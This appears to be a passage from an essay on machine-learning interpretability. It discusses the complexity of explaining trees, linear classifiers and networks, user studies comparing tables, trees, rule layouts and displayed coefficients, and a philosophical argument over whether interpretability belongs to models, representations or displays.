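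A program can easily remove the extra conditions. It takes each condition on the path in turn, lets that input have any value, and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different output. If the case couldn't, the program removes the condition. This took at most 0.4 seconds per tree for the trees from Interpretable AI.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. That definition is questionable, because the tests on a path are also instructions for finding the output. A reader who only wants the output has to follow every test, even if some are not part of the reason for it. The results show that paths are often poor explanations, but they leave open whether trees are hard to use.

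The size of the smallest sufficient reason is also a measure that doesn't depend on how a function is written. For the three-door alarm, it is two sensor values whenever the alarm sounds and three whenever it is silent, with an average of about 2.4 over all 64 cases. The same calculation would work for a neural network.

### The work of finding it

The form still affects how much work it takes to find such a reason. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares many ways of writing a logical function by which questions about the function a computer can answer in polynomial time. This means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

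Counting the cases in which the alarm sounds is a simple example. With the six-test diagram, a computer can start at the bottom and work out the share of cases that lead from each test to "alarm", taking one step per test. The share is 1/2 at *x*₆, 1/4 at *x*₅, 5/8 at *x*₄, 7/16 at *x*₃, 23/32 at *x*₂ and 37/64 at *x*₁, so the alarm sounds in 37 of the 64 cases. With the rules, the computer has to correct for overlaps. Each rule covers 16 cases, but the total of 48 counts some cases two or three times. The correction is easy here because no two rules share a sensor, but nobody knows an efficient method that works for every rule set.

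Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn this idea into a definition of interpretability. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first class. They compare decision diagrams that never test an input twice on the same path (a class that includes trees), linear classifiers, and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

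Their questions are ones a rejected loan applicant might ask. How few of my answers would have to change for the bank to accept me? What is the smallest set of my answers that guarantees a rejection? Do these particular answers guarantee it? How many of all possible applicants who share these answers would the bank accept?

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
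| Smallest change that alters the output | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count the accepted cases | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding one, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder than both, and *#P-complete* problems are the counting counterpart of NP-complete ones.

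Neural networks never do better than the other two classes, which agrees with common opinion. But the ranking of diagrams and linear classifiers reverses between the second question and the last. To find the smallest reason in a linear classifier, a computer ranks the inputs by how strongly each pushes towards the actual output, then takes them from the top until they guarantee that output. Trees have no such ranking, and finding the smallest reason is NP-complete even for them. The method of Izza and colleagues is fast because it accepts any reason from which nothing can be removed, even if a shorter one exists.

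Counting is hard for linear classifiers because it amounts to finding how many combinations of weights stay below a threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that counting takes polynomial time if the weights are whole numbers written in unary, like tally marks, because the written model is then much longer and the same amount of work is small relative to its length. Linear classifiers also allow an efficient approximate count, which neural networks don't, at least under standard assumptions.

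The gap between diagrams and networks is entirely due to form, since either can express every yes-or-no function. The alarm, for instance, can be written as a network with three hidden units. The first computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, replacing a negative result with zero, and the other two do the same for the other pairs of doors. The alarm sounds if the three results add up to at least one. This network is about as easy to read as the rules, though it belongs to the class with the worst results. The table describes the hardest cases in each class as models grow, and a particular small model may not resemble them.

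Linear classifiers, by contrast, can't express every function. They can't compute the alarm, for example, because the pairs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, *x*₄ would each have to reach the threshold while *x*₁, *x*₃ and *x*₂, *x*₄ each fell short of it, and both groupings have the same total weight. Some of the advantage of linear classifiers may therefore come from their inability to express some functions.

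If no efficient method exists for answering a question, a better drawing won't give readers one that works for every large model. But a question that is easy for a computer can still be too hard for people. A computer can quickly check a reason against a tree with ten thousand nodes, which nobody could read. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that their rankings depend on the choice of questions.

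*Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers how much of an input could change without affecting the output, and again finds this easier to compute for linear classifiers and diagrams than for networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that have to hold only for realistic inputs. If a neural network is used to identify those inputs, explaining even a simple model becomes about as hard as explaining a network, so a tree can lose its advantage even though the tree itself hasn't changed.

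### What the inputs mean

Bibal and Frénay take from Freitas the more general objection that heuristics measure only what he calls syntactical interpretability and leave out semantics. For example, a small tree that uses obscure blood measurements gets the same score as an equally small tree that uses familiar symptoms.

None of the measures in this section depends on which sensor is on which door. Suppose an electrician mixes up the wires, and the alarm now sounds when *x*₁ and *x*₃ are both on, or *x*₂ and *x*₅, or *x*₄ and *x*₆. There are still three rules, the smallest tree still has 14 tests, and the description length, the interaction strength and the lengths of the reasons are unchanged. But a guard could remember the original rule as "both sensors on any one door", and there is no such phrase for the new one.

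A defender of heuristics could reply that meaning should be scored separately, as Martens and colleagues do with their measure of justifiability. A separate score would account for a doctor who understands a tree and distrusts it, but not for the guard, who finds the rewired alarm harder to understand and remember. Description length could reflect her difficulty if the code had a short symbol for "both sensors on one door". But such a symbol helps only readers who already think in terms of doors, so whoever designs the code has to find out what the guard knows.

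## What readers understand when form or display changes

Researchers can measure how easily a guard or a loan officer understands a model by showing it to her, asking her questions about it, and recording how long she takes and how often she is right. To test whether form matters, they have to write the same function in different ways. A test of display has to keep both the function and its written form the same and change only how that form is shown. Several teams have run experiments like these, mostly with students and paid online participants, but many changed more than one thing at a time.

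### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees and two kinds of rules. Propositional rules test one input at a time, like the Benelux bank's rule about savings and economic sector. Oblique rules test a weighted sum of inputs, such as whether an applicant's savings minus twice her debts exceed some amount.

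The participants were business students who had never used any of these forms. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, they classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other forms, and in a vote afterwards they clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

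The students were new to all the forms, so no form benefited from prior practice, but the result may not hold for an analyst who reads trees every day. Each case also matched exactly one column in the tables, which makes a table easier to use because a reader can stop once she finds that column. The comparison with oblique rules isolates the effect of form less well. The other forms can usually only approximate a slanted boundary, so switching to or from oblique rules tends to change the function too.

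Different formats did best in other experiments. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Girish Subramanian and colleagues asked people to follow investment strategies, and trees worked better than tables. In 1986, Iris Vessey and Ron Weber compared trees, tables and structured text. Structured text worked best when readers had to find the conditions that lead to a particular action. That task is more like finding all the ways an alarm can stay silent than finding its output in one case.

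Even the way rules are written can affect how well readers understand them. In a *rule list*, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a reader has to keep track of the failures, whereas she can read each rule in a *rule set* on its own. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* that Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested both and found that readers were faster and more accurate with rule sets at describing where a model's predictions change.

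Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of models and asked which was easier to understand. The models came from six algorithms, three that produced trees and three that produced rules. The students found the trees easier. The algorithms had presumably also learned different functions, so the judgements mix the effect of form with those of size and content.

Later papers report this study's finding on size in opposite ways. Piltaver and colleagues write that understandability fell as complexity rose, while Lage and colleagues cite the study as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable. The first summary is closer to the result, which was a negative correlation, but it omits that Allahyari and Lavesson claimed this only for at least one of their two datasets.

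### The size of a tree and the depth of a question

Piltaver and colleagues studied only classification trees and varied their structure. They asked 98 questions based on a public dataset of 101 animals. The trees sorted the animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, using features such as feathers, eggs and number of legs. They chose this subject because everyone knows enough about animals to follow the trees. The 11 main trees had 3 to 11 leaves, with two to four branches at each test, and were all drawn in the same style. The participants were computing students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists in Slovenia and Croatia. All 69 answered the questions about classifying an animal, and 52 also answered the rest.

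*Question depth*, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader has to reach to answer a question, mattered most. For the classification questions, the researchers compared questions one level apart while keeping the numbers of leaves and branches fixed. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and participants rated it harder in 16 of 18. Extra leaves had a weaker effect, and only when the question wasn't trivial. They mattered more when the reader had to search most of the tree, for example to find an unusual property of some mammals.

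Question depth depends on what the reader has to find out, as well as on the function, the form and the display, so two questions about the same drawing of a tree can differ in depth. A loan officer may find a large tree easy if most of her applicants reach a leaf after two tests, and a smaller tree hard if most of them have to be followed to the bottom. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top.

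The wording of a question had an even larger effect than an increase in depth, leaves or branches. When a statement contained a negation, participants took longer to check it, rated the task as harder and made more mistakes.

Size predicted people's overall impressions much better. When participants rated how comprehensible each of the 11 trees was as a whole, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. This is some of the evidence that Pazzani had found missing in 2000, at least for small trees. But the researchers made some of the larger trees by changing how much the learning program pruned, and pruning changes predictions. The larger trees were therefore often different models, with finer distinctions to follow.

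One comparison came closer to changing the structure alone. The researchers combined pairs of yes-or-no features into single features with three values. For example, "aquatic" and "breathes" became a three-way choice between aquatic animals that don't breathe air, aquatic animals that do, and land animals. This let them draw much the same tree with three branches at each test instead of two. When participants saw nine-leaf versions side by side, 42% thought there was little or no difference. The rest had stronger opinions, split evenly between preferring the binary tree and preferring the other. Averaging these responses would suggest that the structure didn't matter, although it did to most participants.

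The readers' training made a large difference on the harder tasks. Experts correctly identified the unusual property of a class 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students. Experts also did better at working out which features of an animal would have to change for the tree to put it in a different class, with 96% correct versus 83%. The two groups did equally well at checking statements against a tree.

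### Giving a name to a recurring condition

The guard's phrase "both sensors on any one door" suggests that a named concept could make a model easier to read. Lage and colleagues tested this in a larger study of rule sets. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed the answers of 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long over one answer. The rules described which foods would please imaginary aliens or which medicines would treat them, so nobody could answer from experience. The screen layout stayed the same while the rules became more complex in several ways.

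One of these was the number of *cognitive chunks*, or combinations of conditions that can recur in several rules. Some versions of the rules defined a name for each combination and then used that name. Other versions wrote the combination out in full wherever it appeared. With the alarm, the first kind would define "front door open" as "*x*₁ and *x*₂ are on", and the second would repeat the two conditions in every rule that needs them. Each participant in this experiment answered questions about both kinds.

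| Change in the rules | Medicine version (seconds) | Food version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more recurring combination | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Naming combinations instead of writing them out | +13.0 | +7.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant input | +1.9 | +0.9 |

The numbers are estimates of how much longer a correct answer took. Recurring combinations and naming them had statistically significant effects in both versions, while repetition had no significant effect in either. For lines and output terms, the paper's text reports significant effects in the food version, but the figures in its results table suggest they were in the medicine version. None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed.

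Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time, as they explain in their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). A name makes the rules shorter but gives the reader one more idea to deal with. Instead, names slowed people down by about 8 to 13 seconds. The researchers suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. They also suggest testing concepts that readers know better or use more often.

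This result is a problem for using description length to measure interpretability, since a name can shorten the message and still slow the reader down. But it doesn't show that the guard would be worse off with "door", a word she has used all her life.

### Different drawings of the same tree

Naming a combination changes the written form. In the last part of their survey, Piltaver and colleagues also tested changes to the drawing. They showed 52 participants pairs of trees side by side and asked which tree in each pair was more comprehensible. Most pairs differed only in how they were drawn, while a few differed in structure. A score of 0 means the two trees were equally comprehensible, and 3 means one was much more comprehensible.

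| Better-rated tree | Alternative | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by the program Orange | Indented plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for features and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Drawn by Orange | Drawn by the program Weka | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

Participants had a stronger preference between a drawing and plain text than between 4 leaves and 10. Orange and Weka are both machine-learning programs, but Orange adds colours and small pie charts of the classes at each node. The charts seem to account for most of its advantage over Weka. They also add information about the training data that isn't needed to classify an animal, so some participants may have been rating how much information the drawing contained.

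These scores call for caution because they are opinions, each based on a single pair of trees. Participants had also just answered dozens of questions using Orange's style, which Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them towards it. Nobody timed them on the other drawings. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment on rule sets, the layouts that people read much faster barely changed their confidence, so opinions may not reliably indicate the size of an effect.

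Meaningful names let a reader draw on what she knows about birds, which may help her follow the tree or may let her answer without reading it. In a pilot study by Yuan and colleagues that used rules about diabetes, participants could guess the answers from features such as age and body mass index while paying little attention to the rules. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore replaced the features with minerals such as calcium and magnesium, and the disease with an invented one.

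### Eighteen rules in four layouts

The main experiment is one of the cleanest tests of display because every participant read the same 18 rules. Each rule had at most three conditions, drawn from eight features with values such as low, medium and high. One group saw the rules as a list of if-then sentences. A second saw the same words arranged in columns, one for each feature. A third saw the columns with small coloured cells in place of the words, and a fourth saw both cells and words.

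Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303. Some questions gave a patient's values and asked which prediction was most common among the matching rules. Others gave a prediction and asked which value of a particular mineral was most common among the rules that led to it.

| Layout | Time saved on predictions (seconds) | Time saved on typical values (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
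| Words in columns | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Coloured cells in columns | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| Words and cells in columns | 18.6 | 9.9 |

The time savings are relative to the ordinary list, which took people about 40 seconds per question. Nearly all of the time saved on the first kind of question came from the columns. Coloured cells saved about one more second there and four on the second kind. The researchers had expected words and cells together to work best, but the extra reading may have slowed people down. Accuracy was high and nearly the same with every layout.

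The reason for the gain is similar to the one Larkin and Simon gave for diagrams. A reader who wants every rule that mentions calcium can look down one column of 18 cells. In the list, she may have to check up to 54 conditions, because calcium can appear anywhere in a rule. Columns take up more space and spread out each rule's conditions, so they might be less helpful for reading one rule from start to finish.

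Aligned rules look much like a decision table turned on its side. This makes it harder to interpret the advantage that Huysmans and colleagues found for tables. Their tables had no overlapping columns, which is a matter of form, but they also gave each input a fixed place on the page, as aligned rules do. Some of the advantage could therefore have come from layout rather than form. Comparing decision tables with aligned rules, rather than with ordinary sentences, would help separate the two effects.

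It is also unclear what these readers understood. Suppose one rule predicts high risk whenever magnesium is low. Someone could split it into two rules, one for patients with high calcium and one for everybody else, without changing any predictions. But low magnesium would then count twice, which could change the most common value of magnesium among the high-risk rules. The answers to questions about such values depend on how the model is written as well as on what it predicts. Yuan and colleagues note that they didn't test whether reading the model faster helped people understand it better.

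### Showing or hiding a formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked more directly about the function. Across four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway.

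The researchers also varied the number of features. One model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used all eight facts. The two models are different functions, since their predictions differed for one of the test apartments, but the researchers describe them as functionally identical because the rounded predictions agreed on nearly every apartment. Only the comparison between shown and hidden coefficients keeps the model fixed. Even then, the two displays aren't informationally equivalent, since a reader who sees only predictions has to guess the formula from examples.

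In the first experiment, 998 people used one of the models and another 252 had no model. Those with a model guessed each prediction before seeing it. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model made significantly smaller errors than the others who guessed. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst on average, worse even than those who saw none. The researchers noticed this second result only when they looked back at the data, but it also appeared in their second experiment, which had 750 new participants and used prices closer to the American average.

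A pilot for the third experiment suggests that some readers learned the function. Participants priced each apartment themselves before the model appeared on the screen. Those who had seen the two coefficients with earlier apartments gave prices closer to the prediction they hadn't yet seen. They had probably picked up that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Someone who locates interpretability in the function, as Räz does, could cite this as knowledge that people gained from a display and then used without it.

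People who understood the model better were not better at correcting its mistakes. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both models valued it far too highly because they add the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the strange combination of rooms. Another possibility was that people who could work out the model's high prediction then stayed too close to that guess.

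The later experiments make distraction a more likely explanation. In the third, people estimated every price before they heard of the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a difference. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and people who saw the coefficients were still worse at correcting it. When the screen also showed a message in red text pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, that disadvantage was no longer significant.

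People who couldn't see the coefficients made guesses of the model's price that were too low, apparently because they assumed it would adjust for the odd combination of rooms. This misunderstanding may have helped them reach a more sensible price of their own. A test that scores only the final decision can therefore give higher scores to readers who understand the model less.

### Data scientists and standard plots

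Most of these participants were new to machine learning, and specialists might read displays more reliably. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools, then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. One tool fits a *generalized additive model* (GAM), which adds up one curve per input, so plots of the curves show the model itself. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs and plots the shares. It can be used with models that nobody could read directly.

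Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into an exercise on predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a sharp spike in the plot. Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant was more skeptical and told the researchers, "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization."

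In the survey, people who used the GAM read the plots more accurately than people who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. But SHAP was applied to a different model, made of boosted trees, because running it on the GAM would have taken too long. The two models were about equally accurate, but the groups differed in function, form and display, so the result doesn't show that the GAM's display was better.

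A second comparison within the survey changed only the plots. The researchers rearranged the feature names on some participants' charts so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the underlying model than the others did, but rated the explanations as no less reasonable. About two thirds of all participants thought the model was ready for use.

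Specialists may also prefer having several displays to having only one. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a study of ten machine-learning practitioners using a tool that could present explanations in several ways. The researchers wanted to know which way the practitioners preferred, but many participants used all of them and asked to be able to switch.

### How large the effects are

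Two of the experiments measured response times in seconds and reported results that can be roughly compared. For changes of more than one step, the table shows the estimates of Lage and colleagues multiplied by the number of steps.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lines of rules instead of two (Lage and colleagues) | Screen layout | 8 to 9 seconds slower |
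| Five recurring combinations instead of one (Lage and colleagues) | Screen layout | About 24 seconds slower |
| Named combinations instead of written-out ones (Lage and colleagues) | Combinations and screen layout | 8 to 13 seconds slower |
| Columns instead of a list (Yuan and colleagues) | Rules and wording | 7 to 18 seconds faster |
| Coloured cells instead of words (Yuan and colleagues) | Rules and columns | 1 to 4 seconds faster |
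| A "what if" question instead of a plain prediction (Lage and colleagues) | Types of rules and screen layout | 9 to 21 seconds slower |

A change of layout can evidently matter as much as a fivefold increase in the number of rules. The ratings of trees support this, since they differed more between plain text and a drawing than between 10 leaves and 4. But the times come from different people reading different rules, and a ten-second difference matters more on a short question than on a long one. The size of each effect also depends on the range the researchers chose. Comparing two rules with a hundred would probably make any change of layout look small.

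The other experiments don't fit on this scale. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured errors in dollars, and part of the advantage of the tables that Huysmans and colleagues tested may have come from their layout. None of these experiments showed several functions to comparable readers in every combination of form and display, which would be needed to measure the effects of form and display separately.

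Someone who thinks that interpretability belongs to the function or the form could object that the layouts changed people's speed but hardly changed their accuracy. Given enough time, readers of the list and the columns learned the same things. This objection is weaker if the definition of interpretability includes time, as Bibal's does. If each question had a limit of 30 seconds, the average time to answer a question about a patient's risk would have been within the limit for the columns but over it for the list, although both groups had the same 18 rules.

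The effect of a display may also depend on the model. Showing the apartment model's coefficients helped people predict its output when it had two, but seems to have made their predictions worse when it had eight. A designer who tested only the smaller model would have concluded that formulas should be shown, and might then have made the larger one harder to follow.

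## The argument that only displays can be compared

Every experiment on readers has to show them something, so researchers never observe anyone understanding a bare function or an abstract form. Bibal and Frénay raise this point near the end of their survey. They write that one could argue that researchers can compare the interpretability of representations, but not of models. One could go further, they add, and argue that researchers can compare only visualisations, because the same representation can be impossible or very easy to interpret depending on how it is displayed.

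They leave the argument there and don't clearly endorse it. In their conclusion they call for separate research into what makes a model interpretable and what makes a representation interpretable, which would be pointless if nobody could compare either. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People understand a model only through something they perceive, such as a drawing or a page of text.
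2. The same representation can be clear or opaque depending on how someone shows it.
3. A study of readers therefore compares displays.
4. So nobody can compare the interpretability of models or representations as such.

The starting point is hard to deny, as long as "something they perceive" includes speech and the answers a program gives when someone tries different inputs. But it concerns how people come to understand a model, and what they understand may be something other than what they perceived. In the apartment experiments, for example, some people apparently learned the two-feature formula well enough to use it when it wasn't on the screen.

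The claim about clear and opaque displays has some experimental support, since people read 18 rules faster when the rules were laid out in columns. But their accuracy hardly changed, so the layouts differed in reading speed rather than in being clear or opaque. One could easily invent a more extreme example, such as printing the same rules in pale grey on white paper.

### The missing premise

Even if people do depend on displays in these ways, the conclusion doesn't follow yet. Researchers who "compare displays" may be studying the displays, or they may be using them to study something else. A doctor who examines two patients with a stethoscope hears only the sounds it carries, but she is comparing their hearts. The argument also needs the premise that anything people can measure only through displays is a property of displays. As a general principle about measurement, this is false, since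 people measure temperature with thermometers and temperature isn't a property of thermometers.

A defender of the argument could reply that displays aren't much like thermometers. Two working thermometers in the same room give the same reading, but two layouts of the same rules gave average times of about 40 and 22 seconds, and neither layout was faulty. There is also no standard display to check the others against. A weaker premise is therefore more plausible: if results change with the display, and nobody can separate the display's effect from the form's, then the results are evidence only about displays.

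Researchers would need experiments to find out whether they can separate a model's representation from its display. For example, they could time readers using a rule set and a decision table, showing each one both as sentences and as a grid.

| Form | Shown as sentences | Shown as a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Decision table | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |

The decision table is ten seconds faster in either display, so it makes sense to call it the easier form for these readers. But if it took 50 seconds as sentences and 15 as a grid, which form was easier would depend on the display. The argument could therefore be right about some pairs of forms and wrong about others.

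The argument would also rule out comparing displays on their own. It rejects comparing representations because the same representation can be clear in one display and opaque in another. But the clarity of a display also depends on who reads it. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a developer and a regulator who read the same plot of how much each feature contributed to an output and disagree about whether it explains anything. By the same reasoning, researchers could compare displays only as read by a particular person with a particular question in mind.

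Designers usually can't choose their readers, but they control more than the display. A bank, for example, also controls its credit model and the form of its rules. So designers' control over the display doesn't single it out as the place to stop.

### The best display of a form

A different response treats interpretability as a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because of what would happen if someone did. Likewise, a rule set could be interpretable even if the only copy is in pale grey print. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, mention a similar definition of opacity, on which a method is opaque if it is disposed to resist people's attempts to know about it, and in particular to understand it.

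To make this more precise, fix a reader, a question and a time limit, and let *P*(*d*) be how well the reader does with display *d*, such as the share of answers she gets right. The interpretability of a representation *r* is then the best result that any display of it allows:

*I*(*r*) = the largest value of *P*(*d*) among all displays *d* of *r*.

A model's interpretability would be the best result that any of its representations allows, so no display could score higher than the representation it shows, and no representation could score higher than its model.

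On this account, a study of readers gives only a lower bound on a model's interpretability. If people get 80% of the answers right with one drawing of a decision tree, the tree's interpretability is at least 80%. If similar people get 90% right with a list of rules, that doesn't show the rules are more interpretable, because readers might get 95% right with a better drawing of the tree.

The alarm's truth table shows how much room for improvement there can be. As a list of 64 rows, it is tedious to read. But each door has four possible states, so a designer could print the 64 outputs as four grids, one for each state of the third door. If both sensors on the third door are on, the whole grid says "alarm". The other three grids all look like this:

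| First door | Second door: neither on | *x*₃ only | *x*₄ only | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | silent | silent | silent | alarm |
| *x*₁ only | silent | silent | silent | alarm |
| *x*₂ only | silent | silent | silent | alarm |
| Both on | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |

The grids contain the same 64 outputs as the list and don't state any rules, but a reader can see that the alarm sounds wherever both sensors on a door are on. A study that tested only the list would probably have badly underestimated how interpretable the truth table is.

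To show that one form is worse than another, researchers would need an upper bound, which they can't get by testing more displays but can sometimes get from the function. If the alarm sounded when an odd number of sensors were on, changing any one sensor would reverse the output, so a reader working out the output herself would have to check all six sensors, whatever the form or display. With the original alarm, she would need only about 3.5 checks on average. This compares the models themselves, so displays are not the only things that can be compared.

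The definition has a loophole, however. If the question is what the output is, the best display is a box on a screen that calculates it. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, describe a program close to this, Prospector, in which a user can drag a marker to change one of a patient's values and watch the predicted risk change. With a box that calculates the output, every model would get a perfect score, though the reader might understand nothing. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask questions that the display doesn't answer, or take the display away before asking.

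### All the facts and only the facts

The definition also depends on what counts as a display of a given form. If a designer is allowed to print the three rules under the truth table, the best display of the truth table will be about as good as the best display of the rules. With enough such additions, every form of the alarm would get the same score.

Mackinlay (1986), in *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information*, developed criteria that help here. He was building a program to design charts automatically, so he had to state principles of graphic design precisely enough for a computer to apply them. One criterion is *expressiveness*. A type of chart can express a set of facts if some chart of that type encodes all of those facts and no others.

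A chart with one mark per car along a price axis, for instance, can't express two prices for the same car, because a mark can't be in two places. A bar chart that uses bar length to show each car's country of origin has the opposite fault, because most people would see a ranking of countries that isn't in the data. Mackinlay's alternative is a grid with cars along one side and countries along the other, and a mark where each car meets its country.

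His other criterion is *effectiveness*, by which he meant how accurately people can read a chart. He built on a ranking by William Cleveland and Robert McGill, in which people judge quantities more accurately from positions on an axis than from areas. Expressiveness depends only on the conventions of the chart, whereas effectiveness also depends on what the viewer can perceive. The viewer's question matters too. A scatter plot of price against mileage shows the overall relationship better, but a pair of aligned bar charts makes it easier to look up a particular car.

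These criteria suggest a boundary between form and display. A page is a display of a particular tree if it expresses the tree's tests, their order and the output at each leaf. Colours and fonts then affect only how effective the display is. If a reader could recover the exact function from the page but not the tree, the page shows another form of the same model. If she couldn't recover the function either, it shows only part of the model, or a different one.

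By this test, a page that lists the three rules under the truth table is more than a display of the table, because none of the 64 rows contains a rule. The four grids count as displays because they contain only the outputs. But their designer had to know which sensors to pair, and the pattern would be much harder to see with different pairs. A display can therefore reflect some of its designer's understanding without containing any extra facts.

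The same drawing can pass or fail depending on which facts it is supposed to express. A drawing of the alarm's tree expresses the tree correctly, including the order of its tests, but the function has no such order. A reader who thinks *x*₁ is the most important sensor because it comes first makes much the same mistake as someone who sees a ranking in the bar chart of countries. She could learn to avoid this mistake, since conventions affect what a chart expresses. Mackinlay points out, for example, that people usually ignore the order of category labels along an axis.

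The test also helps with the decision table, which some authors call a representation and others a visualisation. Bibal and Frénay count it among representations, next to trees and the "textual representation of rules", although text sounds more like a display. The columns of a decision table never overlap and together cover every case. Someone could write each column as a sentence, and a reader could reconstruct the table from the sentences. The choice of columns therefore belongs to the form, and the grid belongs to the display. Both groups are partly right, because "decision table" refers to both the form and the display.

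### Readers with different skills

The dispositional definition gives a representation a score only once someone has chosen a reader, a question and a time limit. One could instead treat interpretability as a relation between these three and a display, rather than a property of any one of them. On this relational view, whether a tree is interpretable depends on more than the tree, just as whether a suitcase is too heavy depends on who has to carry it and how far, as well as on its weight.

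The two views differ about displays that nobody has made yet, not about the results of any experiment. A bank choosing how to represent its rules before it hires a designer has reason to care about the best display each representation allows, while a loan officer with a printout needs to know only whether she can follow it.

Bibal's thesis has elements of both. He defines interpretability relative to the user's expertise and time. His example is a tree ten levels deep, which a user can interpret by following its paths unless she has very little time. He also suggests scoring a situation separately on the user's expertise, the time available, the ease of the task, the readability of the representation, and the readability of the data. But when he discusses measurement, he considers only the "intrinsic ability of the model to be interpretable", because researchers can then study interpretability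 as an objective property. He writes that many people would agree that decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks.

These positions are compatible if the intrinsic ability is a disposition. The structure of a tree could explain why most readers do well with it, just as the structure of glass explains why it breaks. But the comparison with neural networks holds only for typical examples. The alarm's network with three hidden units is much easier to follow than a tree with ten thousand nodes. Krause and colleagues make a similar point about classification rules, which have a reputation for being highly interpretable, when they ask how anyone would interpret hundreds or thousands of them.

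For the philosopher Henk de Regt, whether a scientific theory is intelligible depends partly on the reader's skill. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) quotes his criterion that a scientist can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". One such consequence of the alarm's function is that switching on another sensor never silences the alarm. Someone with a little training in logic can see this immediately from the three rules, because none of them requires a sensor to be off. With the list of 64 rows, she might have to compare 192 pairs of rows that differ in one sensor. Someone without that training might have to try out cases even with the rules.

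Even if interpretability depends on skill, it need not be a matter of opinion. Beisbart and Räz accept that people ask different questions about models and weigh qualities such as simplicity and accuracy differently. But they argue that it is still an objective fact whether researchers have properly dealt with any one of these concerns. Similarly, anyone with a stopwatch can check whether a particular loan officer finds the right output from a particular page within 30 seconds.

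NIST (2021), the American standards agency, defines interpreting a model's output as relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's own goals, values and preferences, which takes more than skill. A loan officer who doesn't know what her bank uses credit scores for could then work out every score correctly and still be unable to interpret one, and redrawing the model wouldn't help her.

### An encrypted printout and a page of weights

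Suppose the bank sends the loan officer its credit rules in a cipher without the key. If interpretability belongs only to displays, the printout is uninterpretable, and we can say nothing further about the rules. But it would be odd for the bank to respond by training a simpler model. On the dispositional view, the rules are as interpretable as before, and the bank only has to print them normally. In Mackinlay's terms, the printout still expresses the rules to anyone who knows the cipher, but it is completely ineffective for her.

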